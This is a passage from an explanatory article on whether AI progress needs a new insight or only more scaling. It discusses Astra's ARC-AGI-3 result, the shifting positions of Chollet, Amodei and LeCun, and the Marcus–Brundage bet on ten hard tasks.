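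The argument from poor transfer also has a weakness. Open-ended work takes longer to assess than a game, so evidence of success will arrive later even if AI systems already have the ability. A scientist may need a year to find out whether an AI system chose a good research direction.

### Can either side be proved wrong?

Someone who believes in a missing insight can name a new one after each success. If models learn unfamiliar games, for example, the missing ability becomes open-ended invention. ARC Prize now wants its next tests to cover self-improvement and open-ended innovation. It had said before Astra that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after the result. But it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and it reported that this prediction had failed.

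In 2024, Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if they often adapted on the fly to unfamiliar tasks. Astra's result comes close to meeting that condition, unless OpenAI trained the model on very similar games. ARC Prize, in an analysis that Chollet reviewed, called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Supporters of scaling can shift their position just as easily, by relabeling any successful idea as engineering once developers have built it into a large model. Amodei's list includes "a training goal that keeps working at larger scale", which could cover both next-word prediction and a method nobody has invented yet. If a new way for models to learn on the job succeeds in 2028, Amodei could call it another use of computing power and LeCun could call it the missing idea.

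Criteria written in advance reduce this problem. At the end of 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten difficult tasks, including writing prize-worthy books and making major scientific discoveries. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI systems would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. Three days later, Marcus estimated that Astra might be able to do one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI.

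The bet can settle whether AI has gained these abilities, but not how. If AI systems do eight of the tasks, outsiders will need to know whether developers used more of the same training or changed how the systems learn. They can find out only if developers publish their methods.
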